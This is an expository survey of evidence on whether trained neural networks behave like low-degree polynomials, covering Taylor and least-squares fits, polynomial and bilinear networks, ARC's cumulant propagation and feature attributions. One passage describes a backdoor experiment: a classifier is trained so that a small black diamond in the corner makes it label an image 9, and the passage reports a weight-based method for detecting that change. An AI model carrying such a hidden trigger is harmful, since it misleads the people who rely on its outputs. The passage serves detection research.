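### Taylor expansion against least squares

Least squares minimizes the average squared error over a distribution of inputs, whereas a Taylor expansion matches the function's value and derivatives at one reference input and may be inaccurate elsewhere.

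A least-squares polynomial fits the network max(0, x + y − 1) much better than a Taylor polynomial does. At the reference point (0.2, 0.2) the unit is off, so the Taylor polynomial of every degree is 0. At (0.8, 0.8) it is on, so the Taylor polynomial of every degree is x + y − 1. Over the unit square, both Taylor polynomials have an R² of −0.5, which is worse than always guessing the average. The least-squares quadratic has an R² of 0.98.

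Smooth activations have useful higher derivatives, but their Taylor series can still fail far from the reference point. The activation tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Its Taylor series at 0 begins z − z³/3 and converges only for z between about −1.57 and 1.57. The table compares the two methods for Gaussian inputs centered at 0.

| Approximation to tanh | R², standard deviation 0.3 | R², standard deviation 1 |
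|---|---|---|
| Taylor, degree 1 | 0.990 | 0.54 |
| Least squares, degree 1 | 0.997 | 0.93 |
| Taylor, degree 3 | 0.999 | −1.08 |
| Least squares, degree 3 | above 0.999 | 0.99 |

The choice of method hardly matters for small inputs. For larger inputs, adding the cubic term makes the Taylor polynomial much worse, because the term grows quickly where the series is no longer accurate.

NN2Poly, the layer-by-layer conversion, expands every activation around 0, so every unit's input must stay small. Morala and colleagues ensure this by scaling the data to lie between −1 and 1 and training the network under the constraint that the absolute values of the weights into each hidden unit add up to 1. With tanh activations, every unit's input then stays between −1 and 1. In one test, they generated data from 4x₁ − 3x₂x₃ plus noise and trained two networks, one with the constraint and one without, each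 with three hidden layers of 100 units. The polynomial closely matched the constrained network but not the unconstrained one. The constrained network learned more slowly.

Morala and colleagues ran their largest test on Covertype, a dataset of 581,012 patches of forest in Colorado. The task is to predict which of seven forest types a patch has from 54 variables such as elevation. They converted a constrained network into polynomials of degree one, two and three. The linear and quadratic polynomials predicted the same forest type as the network in about 99.3% of test cases, and the cubic ones in 95.3%. They attribute the drop to error growing faster outside the range where the expansion is accurate, as in the table above.

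The constrained network's 99.3% agreement with a linear formula of 55 terms is only limited support for premise 1, because the network was itself about as accurate as a linear model. It was right 71.7% of the time and never predicted one of the seven types. On the same dataset, Dubey and colleagues report 72.5% accuracy for an ordinary linear classifier and 96.9% for an unconstrained deep network. It is therefore unsurprising that a linear model could imitate the constrained network, and the result doesn't show what polynomial, if any, would imitate the network that scored 96.9%.

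*HOPE* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) expands the whole network at a single reference input instead of one layer at a time. The method works backwards from the output and passes all derivatives up to a chosen order through each layer. Computing ten orders of derivatives for an MNIST classifier takes a tenth of a second. For images, however, *HOPE* computes only the derivatives with respect to one pixel at a time, so the resulting polynomial contains no interactions between pixels.

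The Taylor expansion of a network with ReLU units or max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest of several values, has only first-order terms. For smooth networks, the expansion's usefulness depends on the size of the weights. Doubling every weight in the first layer multiplies the k-th derivative at 0 by 2ᵏ, so large weights quickly make the high orders dominate. Xiao and colleagues drew random weights at several scales for a five-layer network and found that the ratio of the tenth derivative to the first was about 10⁻¹⁹ at the smallest scale and about 10²¹ at the largest. The tenth Taylor coefficient is the tenth derivative divided by 10!, which is only about 3.6 million, far too small to offset a ratio of 10²¹.

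Xiao and colleagues' method can help check whether a network computes a quadratic, because a quadratic's second-order expansion is the same polynomial at every reference point. They trained a network on (x₁² + x₂)/2 and expanded it at three points. The coefficient of x₁² was 0.55, 0.53 and 0.50, and that of x₂ was 0.51, 0.45 and 0.48. The other coefficients were close to zero. The three expansions roughly agree, as hoped, though the target was itself a quadratic.

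A Taylor expansion needs no assumption about the distribution of inputs, and it suits questions about small changes to a single input. Least squares works better for claims about what a network does across its inputs. A poor Taylor match is not evidence that no good polynomial approximation exists.

### Polynomials trained directly on data

Another kind of evidence comes from fitting polynomials directly to the training data rather than to a network. If they perform as well as networks trained on the same data, the two may learn similar functions. Morala and colleagues mention a strong version of this idea, a 2018 conjecture by Cheng and colleagues that neural networks and polynomial regression are equivalent.

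Dubey and colleagues ran a broad comparison with SPAM, their method for training compressed polynomials. The comparison included bird and wildlife tasks that use human-readable concepts as inputs rather than raw pixels.

| Task and measure | Linear | SPAM, degree 2 | SPAM, degree 3 | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian house prices, error (lower is better) | 0.735 | 0.647 | 0.641 | 0.501 |
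| Credit risk, AUROC (a ranking score) | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.794 |
| Covertype, accuracy | 0.725 | 0.773 | 0.807 | 0.969 |
| Newsgroup topics, accuracy | 0.824 | 0.847 | 0.852 | 0.849 |
| Bird species, accuracy | 0.745 | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.768 |
| Wildlife species, accuracy | 0.393 | 0.461 | 0.468 | 0.458 |

On four of the six tasks, a quadratic does about as well as the deep network. Dubey and colleagues conclude that pairwise interactions are enough to match deep networks on most real tabular datasets. To keep the products on a similar scale, SPAM takes square roots of the inputs before multiplying pairs and cube roots before multiplying triples, so the models in the SPAM columns are not quite polynomials in the original inputs. A second version of SPAM does slightly better than the deep network on house prices at both degrees, but it first passes each input through a separate small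 neural network.

Two models can be equally accurate without computing similar functions. On bird species, the quadratic is wrong on 22.1% of images and the network on 23.2%. If they made their mistakes on entirely different images, they would disagree on 45.3% of all images. The successes also fit Shah's point about variables. The bird images had already been converted into concepts, and the newsgroup data record how often each word appears but not word order.

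The failures are more informative. Covertype has 54 inputs and isn't an especially complicated task by modern standards. The deep network is right on 96.9% of the test cases, while the cubic that SPAM found is right on 80.7% and an ordinary regression on all pairs of inputs is right on 76.0%. A cubic that gave the same answer as the network on 95% of the cases would be right on at least 91.9%. The simplest explanation is that the network learned something that no cubic in these inputs comes close to, although a much better cubic may exist that training missed, because SPAM compresses the coefficients and fits the labels rather than the network.

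### Effective degree in deeper networks

The network that Belrose and Rigg studied had a single hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues reach much deeper ones with their fits along straight lines between data points. They run the network on the blends αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂ of two points as α goes from 0 to 1, and write the fitted polynomial in α as a sum of Chebyshev polynomials with coefficients c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on. Its effective degree is

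ED = Σ k · |c_k|

A normalized version divides this by Σ |c_k|. The formula resembles the one for average sensitivity but uses the coefficients' absolute values instead of their squares. The comparisons between networks used 200 points on each line, degrees up to 40 and an average of 400 estimates.

Researchers tested whether simpler networks generalize better by training ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on the standard CIFAR-10 image dataset with 27 combinations of training settings. For each network, they measured the generalization gap, which is accuracy on training data minus accuracy on test data. Effective degree had a correlation of 0.99 with the gap. The best rival measure, how much the loss rises when the weights are perturbed, had a correlation of 0.94.

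CLIP is a network pretrained on images with captions. For versions fine-tuned on the larger ImageNet collection, the correlation was 0.85 when training used mixup and 0.71 when it did not. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, much like the blends used to compute the score. All these figures are the best result from several variants of the score, and the rival measures had a similar advantage.

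The scores for ResNet18 lay roughly between 2 and 4. The score is not an upper or lower bound on degree, so scores in this range do not mean that the networks were almost cubic.

The score depends on the scale of the output. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with squaring activations to compute known polynomials almost perfectly. A degree-five target scored 2.92, and doubling its outputs raised the score to 5.30. A linear function with a large enough slope can have any score. Normalizing removes this dependence, but the degree-five target then scores 1.17.

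A function of very high degree can also have a low effective degree. One example is the parity of 100 bits, with the same product of inputs used at the points in between. Along the line between two inputs that differ in m bits, each of those bits changes linearly, so the function is (2α − 1)ᵐ, up to sign. When this power is written in Chebyshev polynomials, most of the coefficient weight is at low degrees, and the effective degree is only about 0.8√m. Two random inputs differ in about 50 bits, so the parity of 100 bits has an effective degree of about 5.6, with or without normalization. But no polynomial of degree below 100 explains any of its variance over random bits.

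Zhang and colleagues prove that a polynomial keeps its full degree along almost every line, so comparing exact degrees would be reliable. But exact degree is too sensitive to tiny coefficients for practical use, so they replaced it with the weighted sum. The weighted sum is a good way to rank networks by how much their outputs bend between data points, but it does not measure the error of the best cubic approximation, which is the subject of premise 1.

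The effective degree also changes during grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer new cases correctly. Zhang and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 30% of the cases of division modulo 97. The effective degree rose during memorization, peaked around when the error on new cases dropped, and then fell. They take this as a sign that the final solution is simpler than the memorized one.

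Modulo 97, dividing 1 by 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives 49, 65, 73 and 39. A network that has learned the task has to reproduce this irregular sequence, so the function it learns can't be a simple polynomial in the numbers themselves. Blends of discrete inputs like these are made in a continuous representation, not between the numbers. The network may well have become smoother in that representation, which would be another case where low degree depends on the choice of variables.

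Ordinary training does not seem to push effective degree as low as it could. When Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on effective degree, the accuracy of a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 rose from 87.8% to 90.8%, and that of a larger one on ImageNet rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. The penalty would have helped little if training already found the simplest function that performs the task.

They applied the same penalty to BERT, a language model from 2018, on three text classification tasks. There is no point halfway between two words, so the lines ran between embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent its input text. The average scores rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points, less than the typical variation between training runs. These experiments do not measure how well a polynomial of a given degree fits BERT. Even if they did, a polynomial in embeddings would not be a short list of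 words and their interactions. Methods that mask parts of a prompt and fit a polynomial to a language model's responses do produce such a list, but their variables record only whether each part is present.

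## Low degree in each layer, high degree in the whole network

The digit classifier that Belrose and Rigg approximated with a quadratic had a single layer of non-linear units. Most networks in use have many such layers, and each takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Degrees multiply when one polynomial feeds into another, so a network can have a very high degree even if every layer is quadratic.

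If p has degree a and q has degree b, then p(q(x)) has degree ab. The sum of ten quadratics has degree at most two, but a chain of ten can have degree 2¹⁰ = 1,024. For example, ten layers that each compute 2x² − 1 together compute the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 1,024. No polynomial of lower degree approximates it better than the constant 0 does. This polynomial is easy to read as a chain of layers but unreadable when written out term by term.

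A chain with a high degree can also be almost quadratic. If every layer computes x + 0.01x², ten layers again have degree 1,024, yet x + 0.1x² is within 0.01 of their output for every x between −1 and 1. The number of layers therefore limits the degree, but we can't tell from it how well a low-degree polynomial would fit.

### Telgarsky's sawtooth

ReLU networks can oscillate just as fast. The tent function T rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Two ReLU units are enough to compute it:

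T(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½)

Telgarsky's *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) composes functions of this kind. As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces a full tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, T(x) falls back to 0, and T(T(x)) traces a second tent. Each further layer doubles the number of peaks, so ten layers, with twenty units in all, produce a sawtooth with 512 peaks.

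This sawtooth alternates between 0 and 1 at 1,025 points. A polynomial that stayed within less than ½ of it everywhere would have to cross the height ½ at least 1,024 times, so it would need a degree of at least 1,024. Every polynomial of lower degree has a maximum error of at least ½, no better than the constant ½. Low-degree polynomials also fit poorly on average. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best cubic explains about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ of the variance.

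Telgarsky's earlier paper, *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), explains why depth helps so much. Adding two functions made of k and l straight pieces gives at most about k + l pieces, while composing them can give k times l. A network with one hidden layer can only add the outputs of its units, so it would need at least 1,023 ReLU units to produce the same sawtooth. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) restates the general theorem that, for every k, some network with on the order of k³ units computes a function that a network of at most k layers can approximate only if its size is exponential in k. This limit also applies to networks whose units compute piecewise polynomials.

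Training is unlikely to produce such a function. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) proves that the overall size of the weights must grow exponentially with the number of tents composed, however many layers the network has. The construction also fails if each tent has height ½ or less, because its output then never gets past the fold at ½ in the next tent, and the extra layers only rescale the first one. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) shows that much shallower networks of reasonable size can't predict the sign of a similar sawtooth even slightly better than chance. It argues that gradient descent therefore can't learn it efficiently, even on a deep network that could represent it.

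The sawtooth therefore refutes premise 1 for networks that someone could build, but it is weak evidence about the networks people train. A better counterexample for trained networks is the product of 14 bits, which SGD learned with the help of simpler terms.

### One task, several degrees

The degree of a function also depends on how we write down its inputs. Modular addition, which researchers often use to study what networks learn, shows how much the degree can change. The task is to add two numbers a and b and keep the remainder after division by p. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7 modulo 113.

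One-hot coding represents each number by p inputs, all 0 except for a single 1 in the number's position. Let uᵢ be 1 if a = i, and vⱼ be 1 if b = j. The output that should be 1 when the answer is c, and 0 otherwise, is then

Σ uᵢ · vⱼ, over all pairs with i + j = c modulo p

This has degree two. No linear formula in these inputs explains any of its variance over random pairs, because knowing one of the two numbers doesn't change the probability that the answer is c.

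In binary, each number has k digits, and we add from the right and carry. Write aᵢ and bᵢ for the digits in position i and cᵢ for the carry into that position, with c₀ = 0. The next carry is 1 if both digits are 1, or if exactly one of them is 1 and a carry came in:

cᵢ₊₁ = aᵢbᵢ + cᵢ(aᵢ + bᵢ − 2aᵢbᵢ)

The first carry is a₀b₀, which has degree two. Each later step multiplies the previous carry by aᵢ + bᵢ − 2aᵢbᵢ and adds aᵢbᵢ, which raises the degree by two. For two k-digit binary numbers, the final carry is the top digit of the sum. Its expansion contains the product of all 2k input digits, with coefficient (−2)ᵏ⁻¹, so it has degree 2k, or 64 for two 32-digit numbers. A function of bits has only one expansion in which no term repeats a variable, so no polynomial of lower degree can match the top digit on every input.

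The carry is much simpler to approximate on average over random digits. If we know only the number a, the probability of a final carry is a/2ᵏ, which is a linear function of a's digits. The best linear formula therefore explains exactly two thirds of the carry's variance, however long the numbers are. Addition modulo 2ᵏ drops that carry and keeps the k digits below it. The top remaining digit also has degree 2k, but no linear formula explains any of its variance. For 8-digit numbers, the best quadratic explains less than 0.01%, and the best cubic explains about two thirds.

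One-hot coding makes the task quadratic, but it does the same for every function of two symbols, including a table filled in at random, because f(a, b) is the sum of f(i, j)·uᵢvⱼ over all pairs. The coefficients are the table's entries, so with p = 113 the polynomial has 12,769 products, one for each sum that a network could memorize. Likewise, when a transformer first memorized and then generalized on division modulo 97, both the memorized and the general solution had degree at most two in one-hot inputs. For a text of N tokens, one-hot coding guarantees only that the degree is at most N.

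### How trained networks add

Networks that learn modular addition use a shorter description than the table. For a frequency w, which is a whole multiple of 2π/p, the school formula for the cosine of a sum gives

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

A network can give each possible answer c the score Σ cos(w(a + b − c)), summed over several frequencies w. The cosines all peak at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere. For each c, the score is quadratic in the sines and cosines of wa and wb, which are linear in the one-hot inputs.

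Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives weights that do this in a two-layer network. According to *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), the units in Gromov's network square their inputs. A unit can add a wave in a to a wave in b and square the sum, which yields a wave in a + b along with other terms. With suitable phases, the other terms cancel across units. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that trained two-layer networks work this way and describes the cancellation as a majority vote. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, later removes frequencies the network doesn't need.

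*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work that found three to eight frequencies in one-layer transformers and about p/2 in simpler networks. Earlier work also found that different training settings can lead to different mechanisms, called "clock" and "pizza", and that one network can contain both. A polynomial fitted to a network's outputs can't distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same outputs.

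Researchers have removed the waves from trained networks, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) counts the results as strong evidence that generalization depends on them. The paper notes that these results don't explain why training finds waves. To explain this, it starts from the training data and traces which waves the largest terms in the gradient favor.

For this task, a good explanation involves a quadratic whose variables are waves that researchers had to discover inside the network. The coefficients on the original inputs would have shown only an addition table.

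### Layers that are exactly quadratic

Some researchers build polynomial layers into the network instead of approximating it afterwards. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of its input, unit by unit:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Here W and V are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Another matrix, P, then combines the units into outputs. The layer closely resembles SwiGLU, a layer common in current language models, except that SwiGLU applies a non-linear function to one of the two factors before multiplying.

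If w and v are matching rows of W and V, the unit computes (w·x)(v·x), which is the sum of wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ over all pairs of inputs. Each output is a sum of these units weighted by P, so it is a quadratic form xᵀQx, where the matrix Q holds one coefficient for each pair of inputs. Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are equal, we can make Q symmetric by replacing Qᵢⱼ and Qⱼᵢ with their average, without changing the output. Biases add linear and constant terms, which fit the same formula if we append a constant 1 to the input.

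A symmetric matrix has an eigendecomposition, which turns the quadratic form into a weighted sum of squares:

xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ (eᵢ·x)²

The eigenvectors eᵢ are perpendicular directions in the input, and the eigenvalues λᵢ are their weights. For the product xy, the decomposition is ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², which replaces the interaction with two patterns, one that raises the output and one that lowers it. For images, the decomposition turns hundreds of thousands of coefficients into patterns that people can look at in order of importance.

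Pearce, Dooms and colleagues did this for networks trained on MNIST digits in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024). Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive patterns detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. Keeping only a handful of patterns per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Retraining produced nearly the same top patterns, with a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9.

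Pearce and colleagues also used the patterns to predict the network's behavior. Networks trained without added noise had patterns concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. From these patterns, they built masks by hand that made the network misclassify digits, without running it first. In another test, they trained a network to output "true" when an image resembled either a particular 1 or its photographic negative. One eigenvector stood out, and it looked like the target. Because a square gives the same value for a pattern and its negative, this single term was enough, and the task suited the method unusually well.

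Language models are harder because a layer's inputs are internal activations rather than words. Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for directions in the activations that each seem to stand for one thing. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they found an output that becomes active after words like "not" and promotes positive words if the context is negative. This is an interaction, because the output needs both a negation and a negative sentiment. An approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation with the output of 0.66 overall and 0.76 when the output was active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, but two eigenvectors were also enough for a correlation above 0.75 with most outputs in larger models. The full quadratic is exact for the one layer, but its variables still need to be explained.

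### Networks built only from polynomials

If every layer is bilinear, the whole network is a polynomial. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) compares such networks, trained on a set of photographed house-number digits called SVHN, with ReLU networks of the same depth.

| Hidden layers | Highest possible degree | Accuracy, polynomial network | Accuracy, ReLU network |
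|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 8 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 16 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

A linear model reached only 23%. Nearly all of the improvement came from raising the degree from one to two, and going from two to sixteen added less than three percentage points.

The three-layer network can have degree eight, which for 32-by-32 images allows about 3 × 10¹⁹ terms. Dooms and colleagues avoid writing these out by using an algorithm that works through the layers and ranks the internal directions by how much each contributes to the whole network. Removing about 70% of the directions left accuracy unchanged, and removing 90% lowered it slightly. In the first two layers, products with the constant 1 made up about 90% of the coefficients' overall size, so those layers were nearly linear and most of the multiplication took place in the last one. Dooms and colleagues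 could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they look like digits.

This network resembles the chain of x + 0.01x² layers more than the Chebyshev chain. It is some of the better evidence for premise 1 in a network with several layers. However, the size of the coefficients doesn't measure variance explained, and the nonlinear 10% could matter disproportionately. Analyzing each layer separately also misses the structure, since a direction that looks important within one layer may have little effect on the output.

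Transformers can be polynomial too. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) describes an attention step that replaces the exponential with the product of two sets of scores. Each score multiplies a query by a key, and the product of two scores is then multiplied by a value, so the step has degree five. A bilinear layer after it doubles the degree to ten, and twelve such blocks could reach degree 10¹². The layers are still easy to store, because the storage they need grows only in proportion to the depth.

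Riggs (2026), in *tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trained four language models of about 500 million parameters each to measure how bilinear layers and bilinear attention affect performance. The version with both had about 10% more parameters than the standard one and needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Nearly all of the extra data was due to bilinear attention. Riggs estimates that the overall difference ranges from 15% worse to 10% better. Smaller versions did much worse, which Riggs attributes to settings tuned for standard attention. These models also normalize their queries and keys, so a small part of each model isn't polynomial.

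Other comparisons also suggest a modest disadvantage. Dooms and colleagues report that bilinear transformers use data about 6% less efficiently. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) finds a large enough gap in some settings that it proposes adding back a non-linear function, chosen to keep the weights readable. None of these results covers models close to the size of the leading ones.

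In return, polynomial networks allow exact calculation. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute the similarity of two networks' outputs over all Gaussian inputs from the weights, layer by layer, without running either network. To test this, they trained an SVHN classifier with a single bilinear layer to label any image with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. It did so 96% of the time, while its accuracy on normal images stayed at 81%. Comparing outputs on normal images barely distinguished the network before this training from the network after it. The weight-based score distinguished them more clearly, especially when restricted to the output for 9. But the method needs an untampered version for comparison, and it is more reliable at detecting a change than at identifying the part responsible.

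They also trained a bilinear layer on addition modulo 113. Its accuracy on unseen sums jumped from chance to perfect, and the similarity scores show the network reorganizing its frequencies long after that jump. Every solution has degree two, so the degree could not have revealed either change.

Polynomials can also help interpret the internals of ordinary networks. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses quadratic functions to describe a language model's activations and finds curved, multi-dimensional structures that single directions would miss. As with the waves in modular addition, these polynomials are functions of the network's internal variables.

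### Passing a summary from layer to layer

An ordinary ReLU network doesn't allow exact calculation, but we can still answer some questions about the whole network by using low-order approximations in each layer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to predict AI systems' behavior from their weights, published a method of this kind in May 2026. It estimates a network's average output over Gaussian inputs. The usual approach is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results.

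The method, cumulant propagation, summarizes the values in each layer by their low-order cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of order three and above measure departures from a Gaussian distribution, for which they are all zero. Wu and colleagues choose a highest order K and proceed as follows.

1. Begin with the inputs, which are independent standard Gaussians. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
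2. Multiply by the layer's weights W. The means μ become Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. Similar rules, also exact, apply to the higher orders.
3. Apply the activation function. Expand it in Hermite polynomials, using a Gaussian with each unit's own mean and variance, and combine the coefficients with the incoming cumulants to estimate the outgoing ones up to order K.
4. Repeat for every layer. The means at the end are the estimate.

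The approximation happens in step 3. Take two ReLU units whose inputs are standard Gaussians with correlation r. The covariance of their outputs is

r/4 + 0.080r² + 0.0066r⁴ + …

The first term comes from the linear part of the ReLU, the second from the quadratic part, and so on. In a random network 256 units wide, r is typically around 1/16, and the linear term alone is within about 2% of the total. A low-degree approximation is accurate here because wide random layers make different units nearly independent.

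That reasoning fails for a unit compared with itself, where r is 1. The linear term then misses about a quarter of the unit's variance, and widening the network doesn't reduce the error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such quantities separately, using expansions of the activation's powers. When they removed this correction and a related one, the method lost its advantage over sampling.

The full method has a mean-squared error of order 1/nᴷ for width n. The polynomial for a network of four quadratic layers with 256 inputs could have about 3 × 10²⁵ terms, but the network's third-order cumulants in any layer come to fewer than 17 million numbers. The method predicts an average over inputs and doesn't describe the network's output for any particular input.

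### The theorem and the tests

For a network of width n, sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to estimate an average with a mean-squared error of ε², because it needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² steps each. Wu and colleagues prove that a version of their method takes time of order n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activations and independent Gaussian weights. The error is averaged over these random weights as the width grows. The tolerance ε² must also shrink at least as fast as 1/n², but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For looser tolerances, they prove only that the method matches sampling.

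The experiments used ReLUs, which the theorem doesn't cover, and compared the methods by the number of arithmetic operations. For random networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions had a mean-squared error roughly 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling's, and they remained more accurate over budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when K reached 4. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the code often takes longer to run than sampling does, because nobody has seriously optimized it.

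The advantage was greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last layer of ReLUs with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a small probability. A sample of N inputs will usually contain no example of an event whose probability is well below 1/N. Using the same computation as 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. It outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly a hundred times smaller than that.

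Depth remains a problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows like (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, whereas the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. ARC has since run a public contest to find better methods for random networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep in the first phase, and 1,024 wide and 16 deep in the second, which closed in October 2026.

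### From random networks to trained ones

Premise 1 is about trained networks, where the argument for low order is much weaker. Random weights keep the units nearly independent and their inputs nearly Gaussian. Training can make many units act together, so particular high-order cumulants may matter more than the low-order ones the method tracks. ARC acknowledges that good estimates for trained networks are hard to produce "even for tiny models".

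Wu and colleagues describe an early attempt by Fischer and colleagues (2022), who used means and covariances, calculated separately for each class of input, to train small networks on tasks such as MNIST. In their own early attempt, Wu and colleagues used cumulant estimates to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked but was slightly less efficient than SGD, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable as the student moves away from its random start.

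ARC plans to follow a network through training and record structure as it appears, to determine which high-order cumulants the estimator should track. It aims to match or beat sampling with the same amount of compute, and would use the same standard to judge whether it has understood a network. An ARC researcher, giving a personal view, lists "treat every function as a low-degree polynomial" among the unproven approximations that such estimates can rely on. The researcher expects that when such an approximation fails, some structure in the network explains the failure, but adds that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

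## Feature attributions as low-degree polynomials

Many people already explain models with low-degree polynomials without calling them that. The most common feature attributions, such as a score for each word of a review, are the coefficients of a polynomial of degree one, and newer methods add terms for interactions. The polynomial's variables record only whether each part of one particular input is present.

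### One input as a function of bits

We divide a single input into n parts, which may be words, sentences or patches of an image. Masking a part means replacing it with something uninformative, such as a placeholder for an unknown word or a blurred patch. Each part is either present or masked, so the input has 2ⁿ versions. Running the model on a version gives a number f(S), where S is the set of parts still present. For a classifier, this number is usually the score of one class. For a model that writes text, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely the model is to give its original answer when run on the masked version.

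The result is a function of n bits, so it has an exact Fourier expansion with no term of degree above n, whatever the model's architecture. Whether a few low-degree terms approximate the function well remains an open question.

This function describes the model only on masked versions of one input. Two 300-word reviews give two functions with different variables, and neither predicts what the model would do if someone changed "never" to "always", because masking only removes words. Even if a quadratic perfectly fitted the masked versions of every review, each review would have its own quadratic, and the network as a whole might not be close to a quadratic. Evidence from masking therefore supports only a local version of premise 1.

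### Attributions as least-squares fits

Several familiar attributions come from the polynomial p that minimizes a weighted squared error over all versions of the input:

Σ w(S) · (f(S) − p(S))²

Let xᵢ be 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is masked. The coefficient of xᵢ in p is the score of part i, and the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ is the interaction between parts i and j. The methods differ in the degree of p and in the weights w(S). In the table, s is the number of parts present.

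| Score | Degree | Weight of a version | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | Falls exponentially with distance from the full input | Penalty on the total size of the coefficients |
| Banzhaf value | 1 | Equal for all versions | None |
| Shapley value | 1 | Proportional to 1/(C(n, s) · s · (n − s)) | Exact when all parts are present and when none are |
| Faith-Banzhaf | Any chosen degree | Equal for all versions | None |
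| Faith-Shap | Any chosen degree | Same as for the Shapley value | Same as for the Shapley value |

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Its penalty sets many coefficients to zero, which shortens the explanation.

The Banzhaf and Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, and their usual definitions involve no polynomials. The Banzhaf value of a part is the average change in the output when it is added to a random selection of the other parts. The Shapley value is the average change when the part is added in a sequence where all the parts are added one at a time in random order. Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that the Shapley values are also the coefficients of a weighted linear regression, as Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) recount in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. The regression gives more weight to versions with very few or very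 many parts. With ten parts, a version with one part present gets 70 times the weight of a version with five.

Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf extend the Shapley and Banzhaf values to interactions. Faith-Banzhaf weights all masks equally, so it minimizes the ordinary mean-squared error over random masks. The result is the Fourier expansion cut off at the chosen degree and rewritten with variables of 0 and 1. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) prove in *Faith-Shap* that their index is the only one of this least-squares kind with four properties carried over from the Shapley value. It is linear in f, treats interchangeable parts alike, gives no interactions to a part that has no effect, and has scores that add up to the difference between the full and the fully masked output.

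Different definitions of an interaction can give it opposite signs. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person present adds 1 to the result, and each pair present subtracts 0.1 because the two may not cooperate. At degree two, Faith-Shap gives each pair a score of −0.091. Shapley-Taylor, an earlier index, scores each person by what they achieve alone, which is 0 here. The 55 pairs then have to account for the whole result of 5.5, so each pair scores +0.1. A reader who sees only the coefficients would conclude from Faith-Shap that people hinder each other and from Shapley-Taylor that they help each other.

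### Two words that matter only together

Kang and colleagues describe how masking "never" in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" changes a model's prediction from positive to negative. A simplified function for this effect outputs +1 if "never" and "fails" are both present or both masked, and −1 if only one is present.

Adding "never" raises the output by 2 when "fails" is present and lowers it by 2 when "fails" is masked. These changes cancel, so the Banzhaf and Shapley values of "never" are both 0. By symmetry, so are those of "fails". Both words get a linear score of zero, although the output depends only on them. If a and b stand for "never" and "fails", with +1 for a present word and −1 for a masked one, the interaction term ab describes the function exactly.

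LIME gives a different answer because it weights versions near the original more heavily. If each masked word halves a version's weight, each word scores 2/3 before the penalty. The positive scores correctly indicate that masking either word alone lowers the output. But they also imply that masking both would lower it further, while masking both returns the output to +1.

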